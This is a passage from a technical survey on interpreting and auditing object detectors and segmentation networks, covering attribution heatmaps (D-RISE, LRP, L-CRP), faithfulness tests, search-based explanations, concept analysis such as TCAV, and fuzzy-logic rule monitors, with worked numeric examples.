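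*Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) restyled objects to test two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Texture affected the class score more than the position of the box, and it mattered more for large objects than for small ones. A detector may therefore locate a restyled object correctly but give it the wrong label.

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) reports a related result for models that assign a class to every pixel. On one dataset, the average overlap score was 60.0% after a change to an object's material and 80.5% after a change to its colour. On a second dataset, the two scores were much closer (39.2% and 41.9%).

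Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether training on restyled images helps a detector. They gave Faster R-CNN a backbone trained on both ordinary and restyled ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones. AP on COCO, at an IoU of 0.5, rose from 52.3 to 55.2. With a backbone trained only on restyled photographs, AP was 51.9, although that backbone had the strong shape preference. The gain may therefore come from more varied training images rather than a preference for shape.

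None of these studies removes shape, texture and colour from a detector's images one at a time. Shuffling a whole photograph scatters the object and leaves no single correct box, so the tester could instead alter only the pixels inside the object's outline and check the class score at the object's original position. Drawing the tile lines on an unshuffled object would show how much of the drop in score comes from the lines.

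## Tracing one detection to image regions and internal features

The tests described so far change something the tester already suspects, such as the background or the texture. Attribution starts with one detection and estimates which parts of the image, or which internal features, produced it. It can reveal a cue nobody had suspected, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Because the result is an estimate, testers usually confirm it by changing the image or the network.

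### One box among many

For a classifier, the quantity to explain is a single number, such as the score for "boat". A detector produces many candidate boxes, so the tester has to choose one. Hiding part of the image also moves the boxes, so the box that corresponds to the original detection may appear anywhere in the new output, or not at all.

Attribution methods designed for classifiers work poorly for tracing a single detection. Grad-CAM, one of the most common, weights the feature maps of one layer by how strongly they affect a score and adds them up. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, applied it to one person detected by YOLOv3, and the heatmap highlighted all the similar objects in the photograph.

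D-RISE (2021) takes a photograph and one box to explain, and uses only the detector's inputs and outputs. To make a mask, a program fills a 16-by-16 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph, and crops it at a random offset. Multiplying the photograph by this mask blacks out about half of it. The program makes 5,000 masks and runs the detector on each masked copy.

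It then compares every candidate box in a masked copy with the original detection:

similarity = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Class similarity is the cosine similarity of the two sets of class probabilities, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. Objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't compute it. D-RISE multiplies the three factors, so a box with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7 scores about 0.50. A box in the right place with the wrong label, such as "car", scores close to 0.

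Each mask's weight is the highest similarity in its masked copy, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks. Suppose a photograph of a boat has only three regions, and each mask leaves two visible.

| Visible regions | Highest similarity |
|---|---|
| hull and water | 0.9 |
| hull and sky | 0.6 |
| water and sky | 0.1 |

The hull's total is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, the water's is 1.0 and the sky's is 0.7. Most of the sky's 0.7 comes from the mask it shares with the hull. Its total would be well above zero even if the detector ignored the sky, so only the differences between regions are informative.

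D-RISE took about 70 seconds to explain all the detections in an image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, on a data-centre GPU. It can also explain a box that the detector never reported, because a person can supply the box and the label. In one photograph, YOLOv3 missed a backpack, but the heatmap for the backpack highlighted its straps, so the network had apparently responded to them and the detection failed at some later step. In another, the detector labelled a television "microwave", and the heatmaps suggested that the surroundings caused the error.

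Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the heatmaps for each COCO class. For sinks, the average heatmap had high values above the box, where the tap usually is. COCO's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had learned to use it.

The D-RISE team planted a fault in a detector to check that the method could find it. They trained YOLOv3 on images with a coloured dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box and the top right corner of every stop sign's. On ordinary images, the model's AP was about 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs than with normal training. A dot on empty background could produce a false "fire hydrant" detection, and the heatmap pointed to the dot. This is good evidence that D-RISE can locate a small, strong cue. A diffuse cue such as water is harder to locate, since a typical mask leaves half of it visible.

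### Passing relevance backwards

D-RISE doesn't look inside the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the heatmaps that exposed the copyright tag, starts from an output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides their shares among the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. Its basic rule, as Dreyer and colleagues write it, is

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

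R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and z_j is the sum of the contributions to unit j. Each unit in the lower layer therefore receives relevance in proportion to its contribution.

For example, a boat score might depend on two neurons. The hull neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. The water neuron has an activation of 1 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 1. The score is 4, and the rule gives 3 units of relevance to the hull neuron and 1 to the water neuron. If two image patches contributed equally to the hull neuron, each gets 1.5 units. The total relevance stays at 4 in every layer.

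Negative contributions complicate the basic rule. Suppose a third neuron responds to wheels and contributes −2, which lowers the boat score to 2. The rule then gives the three neurons relevances of 3, 1 and −2. In a hidden layer, large contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel, leaving their sum z_j close to zero. Dividing by z_j then produces very large relevances and a noisy heatmap. Researchers therefore use several variants. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions (here by a quarter), and LRP-z⁺ ignores negative ones.

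| Rule | Hull | Water | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| LRP-γ | 2.5 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three rows describe the same network and image, and each adds up to 2, but LRP-z⁺ leaves out the evidence against the boat. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method rests on choices of this kind and that studies should report them. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against treating attribution as a causal effect. The water neuron receives a quarter of the relevance, but the score wouldn't necessarily fall by a quarter in a photograph without water.

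To explain a detection, LRP starts from the class score of one box and sets the relevance of all other outputs to zero. This takes seconds because it needs only one forward and one backward pass instead of thousands of runs of the network. The explanation leaves out the box's coordinates, which D-RISE includes through the IoU.

### One internal channel at a time

A heatmap for a detector often adds little information beyond the bounding box. LRP's map for a sheep detected by YOLOv5 highlights the middle of the sheep's body and its head. For a bus identified by a segmentation network, the map covers the whole bus and looks much like the network's output. The tester already knew where the sheep and the bus were. Such a map can support a location requirement, but it can't show whether the sheep's outline or its wool produced the label.

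Dreyer and colleagues proposed L-CRP in 2023 to separate the features that one heatmap mixes. The method sends relevance back from the class score to a chosen layer, where each channel (the feature map of one filter) receives a share of it. It then keeps one channel's share, sets the others to zero, and continues back to the pixels. In the boat example, keeping only the water neuron leaves 1 unit of relevance, which ends up on the pixels that activated that neuron. Repeating this for each channel gives maps that add up to the original heatmap.

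To find out what a channel responds to, the tester collects the images in which that channel received the most relevance. For the sheep, the images for one important channel showed bright wool, and those for another showed faces from the front with ears sticking out on both sides. These descriptions are people's interpretations of a few images. L-CRP also treats each channel as one concept, but a network may spread a concept over many channels, so other methods use concept vectors.

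Selecting images by a channel's relevance is more precise than selecting them by its activation. A channel that responds to the spotted pattern of giraffes is active on every giraffe in a photograph, but its relevance for one bounding box is concentrated on the giraffe in that box.

The relevances of all channels in a layer form a profile of a detection, which a tester can compare with the usual profiles. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, did this for a YOLOv6 detector that finds cars in drone images of floods. They sorted its profiles on the training images into four clusters, which turned out to contain white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. In one validation image, the detector misidentified a roof window as a white car. A channel associated with the side windows of white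 vehicles had far more relevance than in the typical white car, and the method marked the detection as an outlier. This is one selected success, and anyone who wants to use the method as an alarm also needs to know how often correct detections have unusual profiles.

### The context score

L-CRP gives each channel its own heatmap, so a tester can measure what fraction of a channel's positive relevance falls outside the object's bounding box. Dreyer and colleagues define the context score as this fraction averaged over several images. If a channel has 10 units of positive relevance in a photograph and 7 fall outside the box, the score for that photograph is 0.7.

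The score is specific to each combination of channel and class. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responds to wavy textures, such as blankets on a bed, a bird's feathers and the water around a boat. Its relevance for birds lies mostly on the bird, while much of its relevance for boats lies outside the boat.

A channel that responds only to water near the hull could still have a low context score, because some of that water is inside the box. The team avoided this problem for their two segmentation networks by using outlines instead of boxes.

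If the context score is right, disturbing the background should affect channels with a high score more than the others. The team tested this on 60 detections by replacing the background with noise, grey or random colours, at full and half strength. A channel's background sensitivity is the change in its relevance divided by the larger of its values before and after the replacement, so a fall from 10 to 4 gives 0.6. The table compares this sensitivity with context scores from four kinds of map. The correlations combine two detectors and two segmentation networks. The typical error is the root mean square difference between sensitivity and context score, in percentage points.

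| Map used for the context score | Correlation | Typical error, YOLOv5 | Typical error, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 69.4% | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| LRP relevance within the layer | 66.8% | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Activation within the layer | 65.1% | 37.7 | 41.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

L-CRP clearly beats Grad-CAM but only slightly outperforms the simpler maps. Raw activations rank the channels almost as well as L-CRP, but they greatly overestimate context, for the same reason as with the giraffes. On YOLOv6, relevance within the layer does practically as well as L-CRP.

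The test is also partly circular because both quantities it compares come from LRP. Background sensitivity is a change in relevance, not in the detector's confidence. If LRP gave too much relevance to a channel, the error could affect both quantities. Switching the channel off and recording what happens to the detection would be a more independent test.

### The frisbee and the dog

Dreyer and colleagues ran a test of that kind on frisbees. The context scores showed that YOLOv6 used channels associated with dogs when it detected frisbees. The team first painted the dog out of a photograph and filled the gap with plausible background, and the detector then missed the frisbee.

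They also set the three most relevant dog channels to zero, one after another, in a late layer with 512 channels. This lowered the frisbee's logit (the score before it is converted to a confidence between 0 and 1) by about 6% on average in images with both a frisbee and a dog, but made no significant difference in images of frisbees without dogs. This suggests that the channels carry information about dogs and that the drop isn't caused by general damage to the network.

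A drop of 6% seems hard to reconcile with a lost detection. Lowering a logit of 2 by 6% gives 1.88, which reduces the confidence from 0.88 to 0.87. A detector whose confidence fell this little would still report almost every frisbee.

Part of the gap arises because the lost frisbee is from one photograph, which the team chose as an illustration, while the 6% is an average over many. The detector may have been close to missing that frisbee before the edit. A detection counts only if its confidence is above a threshold, so a small drop in confidence can remove a borderline detection but not a clear one.

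The three channels probably hold only some of the evidence from the dog. Other channels in the layer may respond to fur, legs or a dog's posture without looking like "dog" channels in their example images. Information can also bypass the layer through shortcut connections, which pass earlier results directly to later layers. If so, the 6% underestimates how much the detector depends on dogs.

The edit may instead overestimate it. Painting out a dog changes everything in that part of the image, and the filled area can contain odd textures or blur the edge of a disc near the dog's mouth. Editing an equal patch of empty grass, the control suggested earlier for grey rectangles, would measure this effect.

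A tester could also combine the two experiments by running the detector on the photograph without the dog while copying in the dog channels' values from the original. If the frisbee detection returned, those channels would be enough to account for its loss. If it didn't, the loss would have to come from other channels or from the way the dog was painted out. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that dogs contribute to some frisbee detections in this model, but it doesn't support an estimate of how much.

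The same experiment on surfboards gave a larger effect. Switching off three channels associated with people lowered the surfboard score more than switching off surfboard channels lowered the person score. In four published examples, the detector missed the surfboard altogether when the person channels were off. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Because the training images show people in many other situations, the detector could learn to detect them with little reliance on surfboards.

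### Testing whether a map is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network used. The usual tests are deletion and insertion. A deletion test removes regions from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the regions in the same order, and the score should rise quickly.

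Suppose a detector gives a boat a score of 0.9 in a photograph with four regions of equal size (hull, water, sky and trees). The score is 0.6 with only the hull visible, 0.85 with the hull and water, and 0.3 with the other three regions but not the hull. It is 0.1 with only the sky and trees, and 0 with either of them alone.

| Order of regions in the map | Average score during deletion | Average score during insertion |
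|---|---|---|
| hull, water, sky, trees | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| sky, trees, water, hull | 0.59 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the scores after each deletion are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.10. The first map is better on both tests because its deletion score is lower and its insertion score is higher.

The pointing test checks whether the map's highest point lies on the annotated object. Petsiuk and colleagues applied all three tests (deletion, insertion and pointing) to YOLOv3's detections on COCO, and scored deletion and insertion with their similarity formula.

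| Method | Peak on the object | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 52% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 42% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 85% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE scores best on all three, but on deletion it is only slightly better than the plain gradient, which highlights the pixels where a tiny change would affect the detection score most. Deletion scores tend to be close together because blacking out almost any important part of an object destroys the detection.

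A good pointing result is not evidence that a map is faithful. As Petsiuk and colleagues note, comparing a map with the object's outline assumes that the detector uses only the object. For the water network in the earlier example, a faithful map would peak on the water and fail the pointing test. A program that coloured in the detector's own box would nearly always pass, even though its map would not show the detector's reliance on water.

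Testers can also run deletion and insertion on internal channels, setting them to zero or restoring them in order of relevance. In deletion tests, Dreyer and colleagues found that LRP-ε ranked the channels of both YOLO detectors better than Grad-CAM or raw activations did. However, they computed the context scores with LRP-z⁺, which gives cleaner heatmaps but did worse than LRP-ε on that test. Heydari and colleagues found that LRP-ε, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM all did well on a larger YOLOv6, and that ranking by activation was only slightly better than a random order. Grad-CAM can evidently pick useful channels even where it locates them poorly in the image.

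### Controls that ignore the network

A score on any of these tests means little without a baseline. Objects are often in the middle of a photograph and have strong edges, so a map made without any information from the network can score well.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 attribution methods with three controls: random noise, a blob in the centre and a map of the image's edges. The network it tested is a classifier that decides whether a product photograph is real or AI-generated, so the figures don't carry over to object detectors, but the testing method does. On 200 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one area, the edge map had its peak inside that area 65% of the time. Among the attribution methods that produced a usable map for every photograph, the best reached 60.5%.

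The deletion test separated the methods from the controls more clearly. For 12 of the 15 methods, removing the highlighted regions lowered the score more than removing random ones, and the three that failed were all relatives of Grad-CAM. Neither the centre blob nor the edge map did better than random noise. One method that passed had been less accurate than random noise at locating the altered area, so a method can be faithful to the detector even when it scores poorly on location.

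The ranking also depends on the network and on the test. An earlier version of the classifier labelled 96 of 100 altered photographs "real". No map for that version beat random noise, probably because its score barely changed whichever regions the team removed. On the same version, one family of methods had an advantage when the team blurred the removed regions, but a disadvantage when the team filled them with an average colour.

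To check an attribution map for a detection, a tester can delete the fifth of the pixels inside the predicted box that the map ranks highest and measure the drop in confidence. The control is the drop from deleting random patches of the same total area inside the same box. If the first drop is no larger than the second, the map shows nothing beyond the box's location.

### Searching for the regions that matter

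Newer methods search directly for the order of regions that scores best, rather than computing a map and then testing it. One of them, Visual Precision Search, divides the image into 50 or 100 regions and builds a set from them. At each step it tries every remaining region and adds the one that raises the set's score most. The score is how strong the detection remains when only the set's regions are visible, plus how much it weakens when they are hidden.

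With 100 regions, the first step has 100 candidates, the second has 99, and so on, for a total of 5,050. Scoring each candidate takes two runs of the detector, one for each half of the score, so explaining a single box takes 10,100 runs.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of tests in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*. PhaseWin tries all the regions once and accepts the one with the largest gain. It shortlists those with nearly as large a gain, drops the weakest and saves the rest for a later round. It then retests only a few regions at the top of the shortlist before starting the next round. The table shows results for objects that the detector Grounding DINO found in COCO photographs. The last column is the share of the map's total weight that lies on the object.

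| Method | Detector runs | Insertion | Deletion | Peak on the object | Weight on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.244 | 0.153 | 17% | 15% |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.040 | 95% | 19% |
| Full search, 100 regions | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 | 99% | 20% |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 | 99% | 16% |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 | 99% | 18% |

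The paper claims over 95% of the full search's faithfulness for about 20% of the computation. In these COCO tests, PhaseWin kept 92% of the full search's insertion score with 50 regions and 94% with 100. With a second model, Florence-2, it kept 99% but needed only 14% fewer model runs. Both models combine images with text and rely heavily on transformers, so the reduction in computation could differ on a purely convolutional detector.

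The last two columns could support opposite conclusions about the same maps, because the peak is nearly always on the object but more than 80% of the weight is outside it. The weight outside the object doesn't prove that the detector relies heavily on context. Many maps give some weight to every region, as with the sky in the D-RISE example, so an object that covers a small part of the photograph can't account for much of the total.

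The search methods choose regions by how much they restore the detection, and the insertion test measures how quickly those regions restore it. A high insertion score therefore shows that the search worked, but it is weaker evidence that the highest-ranked regions are the ones the detector relies on most in a complete photograph, because most of the test images are fragments unlike anything in its training data.

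The mathematical support for the search has changed as well. The 2025 guarantee assumed that the score is submodular, which means that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, showed that this can't hold except in trivial cases. If G(X) is the detector's score with only the regions X visible, the search uses

F(X) = G(X) + G(all) − G(all without X)

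Adding a region e raises F by G(e) − G(none) + G(all) − G(all without e), whether e is added first, to an empty set, or last, when every other region is already there. If F were submodular, meaning that a region's gain can never grow as others are added, each region's gain would therefore have to stay constant whatever else is visible, and the regions would never interact. But regions do interact in a real detector, where half a hull may produce no detection while both halves together produce a confident one. The new guarantee replaces submodularity with several other assumptions, including that the image divides into groups of regions and that most of the gain comes from the first region chosen in each group.

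The search is most useful for errors, because it can look for the part of a photograph from which the detector would have made a correct detection. For COCO objects that Grounding DINO had missed, the peak confidence of a well-placed box averaged 0.33 when regions were revealed in PhaseWin's order and 0.26 when they were revealed in D-RISE's order.

### Auditing a wildlife detector

Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, applied several of these methods to a detector for harbour seals in Glacier Bay. The detector is a Faster R-CNN trained on a collection of 1,974 drone images, and is a different model from the YOLOv9 seal detector in the background tests. It performed well on output-level testing, with an AP of 0.95 on the test images at an IoU of 0.5.

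The team used LayerCAM, HiResCAM and LIME to make maps for 76 test images. LayerCAM and HiResCAM refine Grad-CAM, while LIME fits a simple model to the detector's responses when parts of the image are altered.

| Method | Strongly highlighted pixels inside seal boxes | Boxes that contain the peak |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 68% | 95% |
| HiResCAM | 59% | 70% |
| LIME | 49% | 92% |

All three rows use the same detector and images, so the differences come from the methods. An auditor using only LIME would have reported that half of the evidence lay outside the seals, while an auditor using only LayerCAM would have reported about a third.

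The team then covered the seals, which removed the detection in 97% of cases. Replacing them with noise removed it in 80%, but blurring them removed it in only 21%. The detector therefore needs image content at the seal's position, but a blurred outline is usually enough, so it can't depend much on fine texture. The team concluded that the detector relies on the seals' contours and not on contextual shortcuts.

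The edits do not establish the second half of that conclusion, because a detector that needed both a seal-shaped object and the ice around it would also lose its detections when the seals disappeared. Editing only the background would distinguish such a detector from one that relies on the seal alone, but the main results include no such edit. Another limit, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that covered or noisy patches look unlike anything in the training images, and this may itself cause part of the drop in confidence.

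The audit was most useful on the detector's mistakes. In several false detections, the detector mistook patches of black ice for seals, once with a confidence of 0.58. All three kinds of map highlighted the ice itself, so the error came from the ice's appearance rather than its surroundings. This suggests correcting the error by adding more images of black ice without seals to the training data. The maps don't show which property of the ice was responsible. Lightening the patch and changing its outline in separate tests would help distinguish the effect of its darkness from that of its shape.

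## Checking for intended concepts inside the network

Heatmaps couldn't show which property of the black ice caused the seal detector's errors. Concept analysis starts with a property that people can name, such as "dark" or "wheel", and looks for it in the network's internal values. L-CRP instead goes from a detection to channels that people then have to describe.

Someone testing a boat detector can ask whether the network represents hulls, whether the boat score depends on that representation, and whether the dependence follows a stated rule, such as hulls counting more than water. Each question needs its own test, because a network can contain a clear hull feature that never affects the boat score, and a score that depends on hulls may depend even more on water.

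### Matching units with labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures how well a single unit's activity matches a concept labelled in images. It uses Broden, an image collection assembled for this purpose, with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. The method runs a classifier on these images and finds the activation level that each unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level. It then computes, over the whole collection, the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with a concept. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

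That cut-off looks very low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises it for this reason. It is low partly because IoU is limited when a unit marks far fewer pixels than the concept covers. Suppose wheels cover 5% of all pixels. The unit marks only 0.5%, so its IoU can't exceed 0.5/5, or 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on a wheel. If it marked pixels at random, the IoU would be about 0.005. At an IoU of 0.04, about 42% of the marked pixels lie on wheels, compared with 5% by chance. Such a unit clearly responds to wheels, but more than half of its strongest responses are to something else.

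Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts belong to single units. They replaced the 256 units of a scene classifier's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of the same units. The mixtures formed a rotation, which loses no information because a later layer can reverse it. After the change, the layer matched 80% fewer different concepts. Single units therefore match concepts far more often than random mixtures do, although carefully chosen mixtures might match them better still.

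For the last convolutional layer, crowd workers accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's. The method also needs images with pixel-level masks, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, and it can't find a concept that the collection lacks. To check whether a seal detector has learned the concept of flippers, someone would first have to outline flippers in many photographs.

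### Reading a concept from many channels

When a concept is spread over many channels, a concept embedding can combine them by giving each channel a weight and adding up the results. For the concept "arm", it computes

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the layer's channels at one position, and p is the estimated probability that the position shows part of an arm. Training on images with marked arms sets the weights and the constant b but leaves the detector unchanged. With weights of 2, 1 and −1, a constant of −2 and activations of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and p is 0.82. The list of weights, called the embedding, defines a direction in the space of possible activations.

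Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, applied this to the detector Mask R-CNN and two classifiers, using legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes as concepts. COCO labels people's joints but not the outlines of body parts, so Schwalbe generated approximate masks from the joints. An older version of the method had scored an IoU below 0.05 on body parts, which marking every pixel could match. Different training settings fixed this. The embeddings worked best in Mask R-CNN, and their directions were plausible, with "hand" close to "arm", "foot" close to "leg", and "eye" the most different from the rest.

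Schwalbe then tested whether the representation depends on the person's size in the image. If a detector had separate arm features for near and distant pedestrians, a test set with mostly near pedestrians could hide a weakness on distant ones. Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between joints, assuming standard body proportions, and sorted people into far, middle and close groups. She then trained some embeddings on all groups and others on only one.

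In the best layers, each single-group direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the general direction, whereas the similarity between two random directions in a 256-channel layer would rarely exceed 0.2. Training on one group also did not consistently improve results on that group and sometimes made them worse. Mask R-CNN therefore seems to use largely the same representation of an arm at different sizes. The evidence is weakest for distant people, who are the most important for a driver-assistance system to detect. The direction for the far group deviated most from the general one, and the test left out the smallest people, for whom COCO has no joint annotations.

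A good embedding shows that a layer contains information about arms, but the network may not use it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* therefore sets two conditions for a unit to represent a concept: the unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing it must damage the outputs that need the concept. Citing follow-up work to Network Dissection, the paper reports that removing a unit reduced performance on a class by only about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. It takes this as evidence against the units' labels. Redundancy could also explain the small average drop, since up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane", and the other 36 may make up for a missing one. Removing all 37 together would help decide between these explanations.

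### From a linear separator to a TCAV score

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", estimates whether a class score would rise if a layer's activations contained slightly more of a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed it for classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether the "zebra" score depends on stripes, the tester collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

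Suppose the layer has only two units, with activations a and b. The striped photographs average (2.6, 2.2) and the random ones (1, 1). If both groups scatter equally in all directions, the best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the averages, so v points along (1.6, 1.2). Dividing that vector by its length, 2, gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

The directional derivative S then measures how fast the zebra logit h changes when the activations move along v:

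S = ∇h · v = 0.8 × ∂h/∂a + 0.6 × ∂h/∂b

Suppose the later layers compute h = 4a − a² − b. The derivatives with respect to a and b are 4 − 2a and −1, so S = 0.8(4 − 2a) − 0.6 = 2.6 − 1.6a.

| Zebra photograph | a | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. In the fourth photograph, unit a is already so active that more of the striped pattern lowers the logit.

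The score does not depend on the size of S, so the first and third photographs count equally. This matters most near the output. If only a linear layer lies between the chosen layer and the logit, S is the same for every photograph, and the score can only be 0 or 1, however small the effect.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, and even a meaningless vector yields a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. The test ruled out a result that had linked dots to zebras in one layer. A concept can pass without mattering much. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is more than three standard errors from 0.5.

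To check TCAV against a known answer, the team trained four networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written into them. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. The team then measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing it on pictures without them. For taxis, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, their reliance on the picture varied. The TCAV scores closely matched both results.

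TCAV also helped explain errors in a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the "mild" grade, and the classifier often graded mild cases as moderate.

The photographs alone define the concept, so the vector can represent something else that appears in them. As *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* notes, if basketballs are the only orange things in the images, the vector for "basketball" may represent "orange". Suppose a layer of the boat detector has one water unit and one hull unit, and the boat logit is 5 times the hull unit's activation, so the water unit has no effect on the logit. If many of the tester's photographs of water contain boats, the separator may give v = (0.8, 0.6), where the second number is for the hull unit. S is then 0.6 × 5 = 3 for every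 photograph, and "water" gets the highest possible score of 1. Photographs of water without boats would give v = (1, 0) and a score of 0. Changing the random photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every run uses the same water photographs.

For a detector, h could be the class logit of one box. The tester could also move the activations along v only at positions outside the box, to test whether that logit depends on water as context.

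### Scoring a rule in fuzzy logic

Concept embeddings let us check a detector against rules about things it doesn't output. The main rule in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* is that heads and limbs belong to a person. The experiments tested Mask R-CNN and the detector EfficientDet D1, using eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles as the body parts.

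The embeddings estimate whether each pixel shows each body part. A pixel's value for "person" is the confidence of a person box that covers it, or 0 if no person box does. Fuzzy logic can combine these values because it allows truth values between 0 and 1. In one version, "A or B" has the value a + b − ab, and "if A, then B" has the value 1 − a + ab. If a pixel has 0.8 for "arm" and 0.1 for "leg", its value for "body part" is 0.82.

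| Pixel | Body part | Person | Truth of "if body part, then person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm of a detected person | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| arm of a missed person | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| empty road | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Averaged over the COCO test images, the rule's truth was 0.991 for Mask R-CNN and 0.977 for EfficientDet. These values are inflated because most pixels show no body parts, so the rule holds trivially there. If body parts covered 2% of the pixels and a detector missed every person, the average could still be about 0.98. The scores can rank two detectors on the same images, but a value close to 1 doesn't show that a detector is safe.

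The images with the lowest scores were more informative. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an object in front split their visible body into separate parts. EfficientDet missed some people whose faces were only slightly hidden. A developer could add such images to the training data.

The rule compares the arms that a layer represents with the people that the detector reports, but it doesn't test whether the label "person" depends on arms. A detector that recognised people by the pavement would satisfy the rule wherever people stand on pavements. To test for dependence, the tester could weaken the activations along the arm direction and measure how far the person score falls.

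### An alarm while the detector runs

The same rule can monitor the network during use, because it needs no correct labels and adds little computation. The alarm value at each pixel is 1 minus the rule's truth value, which gives 0.78 for the arm of the missed person. In the experiments, a pixel on a missed person had a higher alarm value than another pixel about 83% of the time with Mask R-CNN and 85% with EfficientDet.

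A second version raises an alarm for a whole image if the rule fails across a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, roughly the height of a head. With one setting, it found at least 98% of the images in which EfficientDet had missed a person or a large part of one, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. A stricter setting made at least 95% of the alarms correct, but it could find as few as 10% of those images.

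The first setting is probably little better than raising an alarm on every image. All versions of the monitor had the same best score, 0.993 for EfficientDet, on a measure that gives most weight to recall. Raising an alarm on every image would get that score if between 57% and 60% of the images contained such an error, and about the same share of the alarms would be correct. The stricter setting is clearly better than chance, so the monitor seems more useful for identifying a few errors with high certainty than for catching nearly all of them.

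The reverse rule, that every detected person must have a body part, is meant to catch false detections. Only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's person boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false by the paper's definition, and most of the rule's alarms were wrong.

The monitor uses the same internal layers as the detector, so both can fail on the same image. If a dark coat produces almost no signal in the backbone, the detector misses the person and no arm is detected from the embeddings. The rule is then satisfied, so the monitor gives no warning. A monitor with its own camera or network would be less likely to fail in the same way.

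### Proving that wheels outweigh wings

A rule can also compare the strength of two concepts. For example, when a classifier outputs "truck", "wheels" should be stronger than "wings". In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) wrote 522 such rules for a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. They measured the strengths using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP converts an image or a text into a vector of 512 numbers. The vectors for a photograph of a truck and the words "a photo of a truck" point in similar directions.

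The team averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention wheels to get a direction for "wheels", so nobody had to mark wheels in images. They then fitted a map, z = Mx + d, that converts ResNet18's 512 final features x into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image. They measured the strength of "wheels" in an image as the cosine similarity between z and the wheel direction.

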